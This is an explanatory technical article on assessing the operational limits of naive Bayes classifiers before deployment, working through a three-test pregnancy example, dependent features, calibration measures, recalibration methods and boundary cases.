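# Assessing the operational limits of a naive Bayes classifier before deployment

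## How a naive Bayes classifier decides, and what an operational limit is

A naive Bayes classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories by probability. It treats each measured property of the input (a feature) as separate evidence for or against a category, and adds up the evidence. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, among cases of the same category, one feature carries no information about another. This is rarely true, but people use the method anyway because it is fast, needs little training data and often picks the right category. *Naive Bayes*, a manual page for the machine-learning software library scikit-learn, lists document classification and spam filtering as the method's best-known successes.

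Such a classifier is usually the categorisation function of a larger system, assigning each input to a category so that other parts can act on the result. In a mail system, the classifier returns "spam" and another component moves the message to a folder that users rarely check. The classifier's arithmetic doesn't account for what happens next, so the people responsible for the whole system have to decide how many errors of each kind are acceptable. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) gives the home pregnancy test as a very simple example. The test uses one feature, the concentration of certain hormones in urine, and it can miss a pregnancy or raise a false alarm. These errors have different consequences. Someone must set the threshold between the two answers before the test goes into use, and moving it makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely.

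### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Write c for a category and f₁, …, fₙ for the feature values of one input. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the category once the features are in:

p(c | f₁, …, fₙ) = p(c) · p(f₁, …, fₙ | c) / p(f₁, …, fₙ)

The term p(c) is the prior, the share of cases that belong to c before anyone looks at the features. The difficult term is p(f₁, …, fₙ | c), the probability of this exact combination of values within the category. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so thirty features would require over a billion estimates per category. The naive assumption replaces the combination with a product:

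p(c | f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ p(c) · p(f₁ | c) · p(f₂ | c) · … · p(fₙ | c)

Thirty features now need thirty estimates per category. The formula omits the denominator because it is the same for every category and cannot affect which one scores highest.

When there are only two categories, it is easier to work with their ratio. Dividing the product for c by the product for "not c" and taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

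log-odds(c | f₁, …, fₙ) = log [p(c) / p(not c)] + Σ log [p(fᵢ | c) / p(fᵢ | not c)]

The log-odds of a category is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that the case is not in it. Zero means an even chance. Each term in the sum on the right is a weight of evidence, which is the amount that one feature value adds to the log-odds. It is positive if the value is more common in c than outside it, and negative if it is less common. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012; first published in 2003) defines the classifier in this form. The classifier outputs c when the log-odds reaches a threshold, and a probability threshold of p becomes log(p / (1 − p)) on the log-odds scale. This form is useful for finding limits because a wrong decision has to come from something in the sum, either a wrong prior, a wrong weight, a wrong feature value, or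 evidence counted twice.

Training consists of counting. The prior is the category's relative frequency in the training data, and p(fᵢ | c) is the share of that category's cases that have the value. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) works through one patient by hand, estimating the probability of diabetes from the records of 767 others, 267 of whom had the disease. The patient's blood pressure was 110, above the cut-off of 68, as were the readings of 181 of the 267 patients with diabetes and 268 of the 500 without. Those shares, about 0.68 and 0.54, give a weight of evidence of about 0.23, which is weak evidence for diabetes. Multiplying each category's prior by its shares for all the features gives 0.00338 for diabetes and 0.000102 for no diabetes, so the estimated probability of diabetes is 97%.

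If a word never occurred in the legitimate mail of the training set, its estimated probability in that category is zero. Any message containing the word then gets a product of zero for the legitimate category, regardless of the other evidence. Additive smoothing prevents this by adding a small constant α to every count. For a text classifier, the estimate becomes (N_ci + α) / (N_c + αn), where N_ci is the number of times word i occurs in category c, N_c is the total word count of the category and n is the size of the vocabulary. Setting α to 1 is called Laplace smoothing, and using a smaller value is called Lidstone smoothing. The main variants of the classifier differ in what they assume about the features. The multinomial variant uses how often each word occurs. The Bernoulli variant records only whether a feature is present and, according to scikit-learn, treats absence as evidence, whereas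 the multinomial variant ignores missing words. For continuous measurements such as height, the Gaussian variant fits a normal distribution to each feature in each category and uses its density at the measured value as p(fᵢ | c).

### Three tests for pregnancy

Chan and Darwiche illustrate their method with a classifier small enough to check by hand. It combines a urine test, a blood test and a scan, each either positive or negative, and outputs "pregnant" if the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.9. The prior is 0.87, a log-odds of 1.901, which is slightly below the threshold's log-odds of 2.197, so the classifier does not output "pregnant" without any test results.

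| Test | False negatives | False positives | Weight if positive | Weight if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | 0.27 | 0.107 | +1.920 | −1.196 |
| Blood | 0.36 | 0.106 | +1.798 | −0.910 |
| Scan | 0.10 | 0.01 | +4.500 | −2.293 |

The prior, the threshold and the urine rates come from the text of Chan and Darwiche's paper, but the blood and scan rates are reconstructed. *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2021) reuses the urine and blood tests but gives their false-negative rates the other way round, 0.36 for urine and 0.27 for blood. Only the order in the table reproduces the log-odds that Chan and Darwiche report for the two inputs nearest the threshold, 3.327 and 0.619. Those two values, together with the range of urine weights that they say would leave every decision unchanged, determine the scan's rates, 0.10 and 0.01. Anyone reusing the numbers should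 still compare them with the network diagram in the original paper.

Take a negative urine test, a positive blood test and a negative scan. The sum is 1.901 − 1.196 + 1.798 − 2.293 = 0.210, well short of 2.197, so the output is "not pregnant". The same addition gives all eight possible inputs (from unrounded weights, so the last digit can differ by one):

| Urine | Blood | Scan | Log-odds | Probability of pregnancy | Output |
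|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 10.119 | >0.999 | pregnant |
| + | − | + | 7.411 | 0.999 | pregnant |
| − | + | + | 7.003 | 0.999 | pregnant |
| − | − | + | 4.295 | 0.987 | pregnant |
| + | + | − | 3.327 | 0.965 | pregnant |
| + | − | − | 0.619 | 0.650 | not pregnant |
| − | + | − | 0.210 | 0.552 | not pregnant |
| − | − | − | −2.497 | 0.076 | not pregnant |

In the table, the classifier answers "pregnant" exactly when the scan is positive or the urine and blood tests are both positive. A positive scan outweighs negative results from the other two tests.

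In the two rows with probabilities of 0.650 and 0.552, pregnancy is the more likely state, but the classifier outputs "not pregnant" because both probabilities are below the threshold of 0.9. That threshold makes sense if a false "pregnant" is nine times as bad as a missed pregnancy, since the two outputs then have equal expected harm at a probability of 0.9. If the real ratio is different, the threshold is wrong, however accurate the probabilities are.

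Eight rows are easy to list, but the number of inputs doubles with every yes/no feature. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives a full table for a classifier of university applicants with four features and sixteen inputs. It calls the mapping from inputs to yes or no the classifier's decision function. For larger classifiers, Chan and Darwiche convert this function into a decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one feature at a time and merges branches wherever the remaining decisions are identical. Their classifier for a standard data set on mushrooms has 22 features and about 10¹⁴ possible inputs, but the smallest diagram they built for it has only 43,638 nodes. In the worst case, the diagram still grows exponentially with half the number of features, and they put the practical limit at around 50 features. A reviewer can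 therefore sometimes get the complete decision function of a moderately sized classifier with discrete features, rather than just a sample of its behaviour.

### Requirement, condition, point of failure

A complete decision function shows what the classifier will output, but whether those outputs are good enough depends on where and how people use the classifier. An operating condition is a measurable property of use that can affect performance, such as the frequency of each class, the noise level or the length of a document. An operational limit is the point on an operating condition's scale where performance drops below a stated requirement, so an engineer needs to specify the condition, the point and the requirement. Nobody can check a system against "the classifier does badly with poor scans", because it specifies neither a requirement nor a point.

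Suppose the three-test classifier must catch at least 90% of pregnancies, and the three tests err independently, as the model assumes. The classifier catches every pregnancy that the scan detects. It also catches those that the scan misses but the urine and blood tests both detect, which is 0.73 × 0.64, or about 47%, of the misses. If the scan misses a share m of pregnancies, the classifier catches 1 − 0.533m of them. At the assumed m of 0.10, that is 94.7%. It falls to 90% when m reaches 0.188, which is the classifier's operational limit for scan misses.

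The classifier therefore reaches its limit when the scan misses 18.8% of pregnancies. A worn machine or an inexperienced operator could plausibly miss that many, and the classifier would keep applying the same rule with no outward sign that anything had changed. The limit also depends heavily on the required detection rate. If the system has to catch 94% of pregnancies, the limit falls to 11.3%, only slightly above the 10% that the designers assumed. If it has to catch 95%, the classifier fails even under its design conditions.

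Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, approach the same kind of question from the design side, with slightly different error rates for the blood test. A positive blood test and a negative urine test give a 90% probability of pregnancy, and the user wants that probability to be at least 95%. Cutting the blood test's false positives from 10% to 5% or less would be enough. So would cutting its false positives to 5.8% and its false negatives from 30% to 19.1%. Their requirement concerns the stated probability for one pattern of results, whereas an operational limit usually concerns error rates over many cases. But the second solution shows that a limit need not be a single number. When two conditions vary together, the limit is a line, and a classifier can be over it even when each condition looks acceptable separately.

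The operating domain is the set of operating conditions for which the classifier is approved. It should lie inside the limits by some margin, because the limits are estimates. If the limit is estimated at 18.8%, a cautious reviewer might approve scans that miss up to 15%.

### Failures of other kinds

A coding fault is a difference between the program and the classifier that its designers specified. An operational limit remains even when the program matches that specification exactly. The two need different tests, and comparing outputs alone may not distinguish them. Suppose a programmer swaps the error rates of the urine and blood tests, so that the program contains the values in Salmani and Katoen's order. All eight outputs stay correct, but the log-odds change, and the highest value among the "not pregnant" rows rises from 0.619 to 0.630. A test that compares only decisions would miss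 the fault, while one that compares log-odds to three decimals would catch it. The fault could affect decisions later, when someone changes the threshold or retrains part of the model.

Some error remains even when the program and all its probabilities are exactly right. About 1% of pregnancies test negative on all three tests, and their results are identical to those of the far more numerous true negatives. Choosing the likelier state in each of the eight rows gives the lowest possible error rate, which is 3.6% with these numbers, so no classifier that uses only these three results can exceed 96.4% accuracy in this population. The classifier with the 0.9 threshold reaches 95.1%. It loses the other 1.3 points because the threshold is strict, and a different threshold would recover them. Only better tests or an additional one could reduce the 3.6%. A requirement of 97% accuracy would therefore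 be unattainable here, and testers would waste their time looking for the conditions that cause the shortfall.

People most often report average test accuracy, but it is a poor substitute for an operational limit. A program that ignored the tests and always output "pregnant" would be right 87% of the time in this population. The real classifier is right 95.1% of the time, but only 0.3% of its "pregnant" answers are wrong, compared with 27% of its "not pregnant" answers. A farmer who sells every animal classified as not pregnant would care much more about that 27% than about the average accuracy.

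The same thing happens with operating conditions. Take a mail filter and a test set of 10,000 messages, of which 200 are very short.

| Messages | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | 9,800 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Very short | 200 | 80 | 60.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99.0% |

The filter's overall accuracy is 99%, but on short messages it is not much better than a coin toss. Accuracy on a small group of messages could be even lower with the same overall figure. If a group makes up a share s of the test set and contains all the errors, the accuracy inside it is 1 − 0.01/s, which is 50% for a group of 2% and zero for a group of 1%.

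The filter's operating limit depends on how its owners wrote the requirement. If the requirement is 95% accuracy at every message length, the filter already fails on short messages, and those messages should be excluded from the operating domain. If the requirement is 95% accuracy over all the mail, the operating condition is the share of short messages, and the limit is about 12%. If a company moved the filter unchanged from office email to a chat service, where perhaps 30% of messages are that short, overall accuracy would drop to about 88%.

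## Dependent features and overstated probabilities

The naive assumption fails when two features carry some of the same information about the category. The classifier adds the shared part to the log-odds twice, which usually pushes the probability too far towards 0 or 1. In the three-test example, the classifier gives a patient with positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan a log-odds of 3.327 and a probability of 0.965, and outputs "pregnant".

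Chan and Darwiche treat the three tests as independent. Suppose instead that the urine and blood tests respond to the same hormone, and that the blood result adds no information beyond the urine result. The correct sum then leaves out the blood test's 1.798 and comes to 1.529, a probability of 0.82. This is below the 0.9 threshold, so the output should be "not pregnant".

Checking each test separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose that, among both pregnant and non-pregnant people, the blood test is positive for 87.1% of those with a positive urine test and 1.4% of those with a negative one. The blood test's false-negative and false-positive rates would then be 0.36 and 0.106, the same values the classifier uses.

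Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. It rises slightly under this dependence, from 95.1% to 95.5%, because the two tests agree more often and the classifier detects more of the pregnancies that the scan misses. But the share of "pregnant" answers that are wrong rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. If a false "pregnant" is nine times as bad as a missed pregnancy, as the threshold implies, the classifier causes about 50% more expected harm than using the scan alone.

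Overlap between tests is therefore an operating condition with a limit that can be computed here. The decision for this patient stays right as long as the blood test adds at least 0.669 to the log-odds after the urine result, which is 37% of its nominal weight. Equivalently, among people with a positive urine test, a positive blood test must be at least 1.95 times as common in those who are pregnant as in those who aren't.

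Double counting can also make a probability too moderate. If the urine test is positive and the other two are negative, the classifier subtracts 0.910 for a blood result that carries no new information. It gives a probability of 0.65, but the correct figure is again 0.82.

The overstatement gets worse as the number of features grows. If a message starts at even odds and each of its 20 words adds 0.3 to the log-odds of spam, the total is 6, a probability of 99.8%. But if the words come in groups of four that always occur together, they provide only five pieces of evidence, so the total should be 1.5, a probability of 82%. Repeated text inflates the total in the same way.

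### Why the decision is often right anyway

*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) explains why such a classifier can still choose the right category. Zero-one loss counts every wrong decision as one error and ignores the stated probability. Suppose the true probability of a category is 0.51 and naive Bayes gives 0.99. The estimate is much too high, but the decision is still the best one available because both numbers are above one half.

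One worked example has two equally common categories and three features, A, B and C, where B is an exact copy of A, and A and C are independent. If a and c are the weights of evidence from A and C, the correct log-odds is a + c, but naive Bayes computes 2a + c. The two sums have different signs only if A and C favor different categories and C's weight is larger in magnitude than A's but less than twice as large.

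Let p be the probability of the category given A alone, and q the probability given C alone. The best rule chooses the category when q > 1 − p, while naive Bayes chooses it when q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). With p = 0.7 and q = 0.25, the correct probability is 0.44 but naive Bayes gives 0.64, so it wrongly chooses the category. With the same p and q = 0.4 or q = 0.1, both rules make the same choice. The rules disagree on just under 10% of the square of possible values of p and q, even though the independence assumption is violated about as badly as it can be.

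The general condition concerns one input at a time. Let p now be the true probability of the first category for that input, and let r and s be the products that naive Bayes computes for the two categories. The decision is optimal if and only if

(p ≥ ½ and r ≥ s) or (p ≤ ½ and r ≤ s)

Domingos and Pazzani call this local optimality and prove that it holds in exactly half the volume of possible values of (p, r, s). This result alone is weak support for naive Bayes, since unrelated guesses would also pick the more probable category half the time. A stronger argument is that r and s come from real evidence about the category, so the larger of the two tends to belong to the more probable category.

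The condition also depends on the decision threshold being one half. At a threshold of 0.9, the true and stated probabilities must be on the same side of 0.9, so a true probability of 0.51 stated as 0.99 leads to a wrong decision. In the pregnancy example, 0.82 and 0.965 lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half but different decisions at 0.9. In safety work, one kind of error is often worse than the other, which calls for a threshold other than one half, so this result offers much less protection there.

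Domingos and Pazzani also tested the classifier on 28 public data sets. They compared it with C4.5, which learns decision trees; CN2, which learns rules; and PEBLS, which compares new cases with stored ones. For each data set they made 20 random splits, training on two thirds of the cases and testing on the rest.

| Method | Average accuracy | Data sets where naive Bayes did better / worse | Significant differences, better / worse |
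|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 79.1% | – | – |
| C4.5 | 77.2% | 19 / 9 | 12 / 8 |
| PEBLS | 77.6% | 16 / 11 | 12 / 6 |
| CN2 | 76.2% | 20 / 8 | 16 / 6 |

These were strong competitors in 1997, but the 2026 measurements below show that the ranking doesn't hold for current methods. The comparison is still good evidence that dependence alone doesn't ruin the classifier's decisions, because most of the data sets contained a lot of it.

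### Categories that naive Bayes cannot learn

With discrete features, a sum of separate weights can't represent some categories that depend on a combination of values. The standard example is exclusive-or, where a case belongs to the category if exactly one of two features is present. A fault detector might need this rule because two redundant sensors should agree, and a disagreement means one has failed.

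Suppose each sensor reads 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. The faulty combinations are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the healthy ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Sensor A reads 1 in half of the faulty cases and half of the healthy cases, so its weight of evidence is log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The same is true of a reading of 0, and of both readings from sensor B. Every input therefore gets a log-odds of zero and a probability of 0.5, although the two readings together determine the answer. More training data would not fix this, because the estimated weights would only get closer to zero.

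Domingos and Pazzani tested this case with six irrelevant features added and 128 training examples, and naive Bayes got 46.1% right. The score is probably below 50% because they tested on the examples left over from training. Eight yes/no features allow only 256 different inputs, so anything overrepresented by chance in the training half could be underrepresented in the test half. When they replaced the two relevant features with a single feature that had a value for each combination, accuracy rose to 100%.

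Naive Bayes has a milder failure on m-of-n categories, which contain the cases in which at least m of n features are present. A weighted sum can represent such a category perfectly, but the weights and prior that naive Bayes learns may put the cut-off in the wrong place. When trained on every possible input, the classifier wrongly accepts all cases with 6 or 7 features if the category requires 8 of 25, and wrongly rejects all cases with 17 or 18 if it requires 17 of 25. Adding a constant to the score, chosen for accuracy on the training data, fixed every m-of-n category that Domingos and Pazzani tried with fewer than 18 features. The same correction raised accuracy on a mushroom data set from 93.9% to 96.2%. A tester who finds errors on only one side of the cut-off should therefore try moving it before concluding that the features are the problem.

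More complicated categories limit the accuracy naive Bayes can reach, even with unlimited data. For randomly generated sets of rules, Domingos and Pazzani estimated that its error would level off at about 30–35%. Naive Bayes still beat C4.5 with up to about 1,000 training examples, because C4.5 needed more data to learn good rules. A comparison on a small pilot data set can therefore favour naive Bayes without showing that its accuracy is about to stop improving.

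### Why a table of correlations does not locate the limit

The obvious check before deployment is to measure how strongly the features depend on one another and to worry about the strongest pairs. Domingos and Pazzani tested this idea too. Their measure of dependence between two features, A and B, within a category C is

D(A, B | C) = H(A | C) + H(B | C) − H(A, B | C)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a value in bits. D is zero if the features are independent within each category, and it grows as one feature becomes easier to predict from the other. Across the data sets, average D explained 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes did relative to C4.5, and well under 1% for the other two methods. On a data set called Labor, with an average D of 0.474, naive Bayes scored 91.3% and C4.5 78.1%. On chess endgames, where average D was only 0.015, naive Bayes scored 88.0% and C4.5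 99.2%.

Removing the strongest dependence between features can even reduce accuracy. In an artificial problem with six features, naive Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Merging the two most dependent features into one lowered accuracy to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent raised it to 96.9%. Only the second merger let the classifier represent a combination of features that mattered for the category.

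In 2001 Rish, in *An empirical study of the naive Bayes classifier*, looked for a better predictor by generating thousands of random problems. The simulations gave naive Bayes perfect knowledge of every probability, so any extra error came from the independence assumption and not from a shortage of data. The main generators worked as follows:

- ZeroBayesRisk built problems without noise. It took two features with ten values each and assigned some of the 100 combinations to one category and the rest to the other.
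- EXTREME concentrated most of each category's probability on one combination of values and scattered a share δ over the others.
- FUNC1 made the second feature a one-to-one function of the first, then broke the link in a share δ of cases.
- RANDOM drew the probability of every combination at random.

The most surprising result came from the FUNC1 simulations in *An analysis of data characteristics that affect naive Bayes performance* (Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar, 2001). With ten values per feature, δ = 0 means that each feature determines the other, and δ = 0.9 means that they are independent within each category. Naive Bayes matched the best possible classifier at both ends and did worst in between. The dependence fell steadily from δ = 0 to δ = 0.9, so it couldn't have been used to predict the rise and fall in error. At worst, naive Bayes added about one percentage point to an unavoidable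 error of about a third.

Rish and colleagues also prove the result for complete dependence. If every feature is a one-to-one function of the first and the categories are equally common, n features give n times the correct log-odds, so the sign stays the same. The proof requires equal priors. Suppose a category has a prior of 10%, or a log-odds of −2.197, and a feature adds 1.5. The correct probability is 33%. Counting the feature twice raises the estimate to 69%, which reverses the decision even at a threshold of one half.

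Rish proposes measuring information loss instead of the strength of dependence. Information loss is the amount of information about the category that the independence assumption discards. It equals the true mutual information between the category and all the features together (how much the features reduce uncertainty about the category) minus the same quantity computed from the naive Bayes probabilities. In the problems without noise, average error followed information loss closely, and almost the same curve fitted features with 5, 10 and 15 values. A loss of half a bit corresponded to an error of about 13%. Dependence between the features peaked when the smaller category had a probability of about 0.1, then fell while the error kept rising.

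The evidence is weaker for noisy problems, which include nearly all real ones. In FUNC1, naive Bayes always overestimated the information in the features, so the "loss" was never positive and didn't track the error. In RANDOM, both measures correlated with error, but with a lot of scatter, especially for dependence. Rish calls for further study before anyone relies on either. Calculating information loss also requires the true joint probabilities, and people often choose naive Bayes because they don't have enough data to estimate those.

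A table of feature correlations is still worth making because it shows where to look, but it can't establish the operational limit. Across all cases, the two sensors in the exclusive-or example have zero correlation with each other and with the fault, yet naive Bayes fails completely. Two copies of one feature have a correlation of 1 and may do no harm. The limit depends on whether the shared evidence can carry an input across the threshold, and how often such inputs occur. Testers can look at held-out cases where two dependent features agree and the remaining evidence points the other way, as with the patient above. They can also merge the pair to see whether performance on held-out data improves. In the chess data, accuracy estimated by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, explained about 50% of the variation in the effect of merging different pairs, while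 the strength of dependence explained 0.6%.

### Measuring whether the probabilities are right

Correct decisions at one threshold don't guarantee that the probabilities are usable for other purposes, such as ranking cases for a human reviewer or choosing a new threshold when the consequences of errors change. Those uses require a calibrated classifier. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) defines this as one whose predictions match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of cases given a probability of 0.8 belong to the category.

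A reliability diagram shows how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The tester groups held-out cases by stated probability, then plots each group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie along the diagonal. Double counting evidence from dependent features tends to make the stated probabilities too extreme, so points fall below the diagonal at the high end and above it at the low end.

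Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each group it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and it averages the gaps with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

The calculation below is for the three-test classifier when the urine and blood tests depend on the same hormone. It uses groups 0.1 wide and shows the expected results for 10,000 patients, rounded.

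| Stated probability | Patients | Average stated | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 1,364 | 0.076 | 0.170 | 0.094 | 0.0128 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.552 | 0.170 | 0.383 | 0.0008 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99 | 0.650 | 0.822 | 0.172 | 0.0017 |
| 0.9–1 | 8,516 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.009 | 0.0081 |

The ECE of 0.023 obscures a large error for 673 patients in the last group. These patients have positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, and the classifier gives them a 0.965 probability of pregnancy when the correct figure is 0.82. The other 7,843 patients in the group have positive scans and are almost all pregnant, so averaging over the group reduces the gap from 14 points to one. Giving each of the eight test patterns its own group raises the same classifier's ECE to 0.027.

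A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE: a program that gives every patient a probability of 87% scores zero in this population. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) states more formally that calibration is necessary for correct probabilities but doesn't guarantee them. Researchers therefore also report scores that a classifier can minimise only by giving the true probability for each input. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Another is log-loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct category). Confident mistakes increase log-loss greatly. Giving the correct category a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total before averaging, about as much as 13 cases with a stated probability of one half.

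Spiegelhalter's Z-statistic avoids grouping altogether. With pᵢ for the stated probability in case i, and yᵢ for the outcome, it is

Z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √[Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

If the stated probabilities are right, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. For the classifier in the table, 1,000 held-out patients would give a Z of about 5.2 on average. A calibration test would therefore easily detect the effect of the shared hormone, even though the hormone raises the classifier's accuracy.

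### Recent measurements of naive Bayes

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers on 30 two-category data sets, with five train-and-test splits of each. Before any recalibration, naive Bayes was among the three worst on log-loss. It tended to do worse than a program that ignores the features and always predicts the category's frequency in the training data, because the penalty for its confident mistakes tended to outweigh what it gained from using the features.

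*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) reanalyzed the same experiments and ranked the classifiers by the size of Z. Naive Bayes had the worst average rank, 18.31 out of 21. Its average rank for separating the two categories, regardless of calibration, was 15.10. It was in the worse half on both measures in 86.7% of the data sets.

These are ranks, so they don't show how far off the probabilities were in any one application. The experiment may also have put naive Bayes at a disadvantage, because Manokhin and Grønhaug coded categories as arbitrary integers, replaced missing numbers with zeros and did no model-specific preparation. Gaussian naive Bayes would suffer more from such columns than decision trees would. The results look better with more careful preparation. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, the probability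 that a random patient with the disease scored higher than a random patient without it was 0.800 for diabetes, 0.984 for breast cancer and 0.919 for heart disease. Recalibration still improved the probabilities on all three data sets. The 97% that the same method gave its example patient probably includes some double counting, since the features include both glucose and insulin, and both body-mass index and skin thickness.

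In a safety review, an uncorrected naive Bayes probability of 99% shouldn't count as evidence that an answer is safe to act on. Robustness values, which measure how much the learned probabilities could change before the answer changes, are another signal of reliability.

### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the classifier as it is and learns a correction from its output to a better probability, using labelled cases that played no part in training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

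corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

where s is the classifier's log-odds. If every feature occurs exactly twice, a = ½ removes the double counting, and b restores the half of the prior that this takes away.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the held-out cases by score and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities with the smallest squared error. If five cases in order of score have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but overfits more easily than Platt scaling.

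The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression can matter, as the three-test example shows. With unlimited held-out data, Platt scaling fits a = 0.74 and b = 0.21. This lowers the probability for the patient with two positive tests and a negative scan from 0.965 to 0.94, which is still above the threshold, so the decision stays wrong. The curve can't bend enough to correct the error because only some of the evidence is duplicated. Isotonic regression gives the correct probability of 0.82 because the true frequencies of the eight test patterns happen to rise in the same order as the scores. With only 300 held-out patients, however, about 20 would have this pattern, and their observed frequency would have a standard error of almost nine percentage points, so the isotonic estimate could easily exceed 0.9.

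Theory also favors isotonic regression for large samples. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that, with two categories, isotonic recalibration controls ECE as the amount of data grows. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling. In small samples, isotonic regression tends to return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, because the highest-scoring held-out cases may all belong to the category. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested both methods on the outputs of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Its indicator of misplaced high confidence classed 11 of 15 data sets as risky after isotonic regression, compared with 3 after Platt scaling. A stated probability of 1 passes any threshold, so a system that acts automatically on high confidence should cap these values.

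Two less familiar methods did better on average across all 21 classifiers in the Manokhin and Grønhaug study. Venn–Abers prediction, a relative of isotonic regression, reduced log-loss by 14.2%, and beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, by 13.7%. Platt scaling reduced it by 9.8% but helped in only about half of the runs, and isotonic regression slightly increased it. Many of these models were already well calibrated, so the improvement for naive Bayes is probably larger.

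Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments, none of them with naive Bayes, and found that smooth corrections generally beat methods that sort cases into groups. Platt scaling was among the best methods when applied to log-odds, but it worsened results on some benchmarks when applied directly to probabilities. Naive Bayes already computes log-odds, so there is little reason to apply Platt scaling to its probabilities instead. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 are almost equal, but their log-odds, 9.2 and 13.8, are clearly different.

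A correction of this kind cannot recover information lost in the score. In the exclusive-or example, every input gets a score of 0.5, and the best possible correction leaves it at 0.5.

A correction can also go out of date, because it is based on how often each score was right in the population that supplied the held-out cases. Suppose a clinic fits the isotonic correction where 87% of patients are pregnant, then uses it where 50% are. For two positive tests and a negative scan, the corrected output is still 0.82, but the true probability is 0.41. Or suppose the population stays the same, but the clinic switches to a blood test that has the same error rates and responds to a different hormone. The urine and blood results are then independent, as the classifier assumes, so its original output of 0.965 is correct. The old correction lowers this to 0.82, which changes the decision from right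 to wrong.

The classifier's output would not reveal either change, so someone has to collect labelled cases under the new conditions and check the probabilities again. Manokhin and Grønhaug excluded shifted data from their study, so the improvements they measured apply only when new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The mathematical guarantee for Venn–Abers prediction has the same restriction.

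## Boundary cases, where a small change to the input reverses the decision

A boundary case is an input close to the point where the classifier's decision changes. Two common measures of closeness are the margin, which is the distance between the input's log-odds and the decision threshold, and the minimum number of feature values that would have to change to reverse the decision. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) uses a strict version of the second measure for programs that classify DNA reads, in which a read is on the boundary if changing a single base gives a different answer.

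Two messages can have the same margin but differ greatly in how many words must be deleted to bring them to even odds. Suppose two messages each have a log-odds of spam of 6, starting from even odds. One contains 20 words that add 0.3 each, and the other contains a single suspicious word that adds 6. Deleting the suspicious word brings its message back to even odds, while the other message would have to lose all 20 words.

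The three-test classifier gives these values at its threshold of 0.9:

| Urine | Blood | Scan | Output | Margin | Fewest changes | Results to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | pregnant | 7.92 | 2 | scan and either other test |
| + | − | + | pregnant | 5.21 | 1 | scan |
| − | + | + | pregnant | 4.81 | 1 | scan |
| − | − | + | pregnant | 2.10 | 1 | scan |
| + | + | − | pregnant | 1.13 | 1 | urine or blood |
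| + | − | − | not pregnant | 1.58 | 1 | blood or scan |
| − | + | − | not pregnant | 1.99 | 1 | urine or scan |
| − | − | − | not pregnant | 4.69 | 1 | scan |

Reversing the decision takes two changed results when all three tests are positive, but only one in the other seven patterns, even though their margins range from 1.13 to 5.21. A patient with positive urine and scan results and a negative blood test has a stated probability of 99.9%, but one wrong scan result would still reverse the decision.

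With a threshold of one half, the two measures even rank patients in opposite orders. A patient with positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan has a margin of 3.33, and two results have to change to reverse the decision. A patient with a positive scan and negative urine and blood tests has a larger margin, 4.30, but only one result has to change.

The margin is the better guide when a prior or weight may be slightly wrong, because such an error shifts the log-odds only a little. A typing mistake or failed sensor replaces a whole feature value, so for those errors it is more useful to count how many values must change to reverse the decision. If the tests err independently, only about 10% of patients have a margin below 2, but 63% are one wrong result away from the opposite decision. A reviewer who looked only at margins would greatly underestimate how many decisions depend on the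 scan.

*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) describes a compromise in which the distance between two inputs weights each changed value by its effect on the classifier's scores. In the three-test example, a changed scan result counts 2.5 times as much as a changed blood result.

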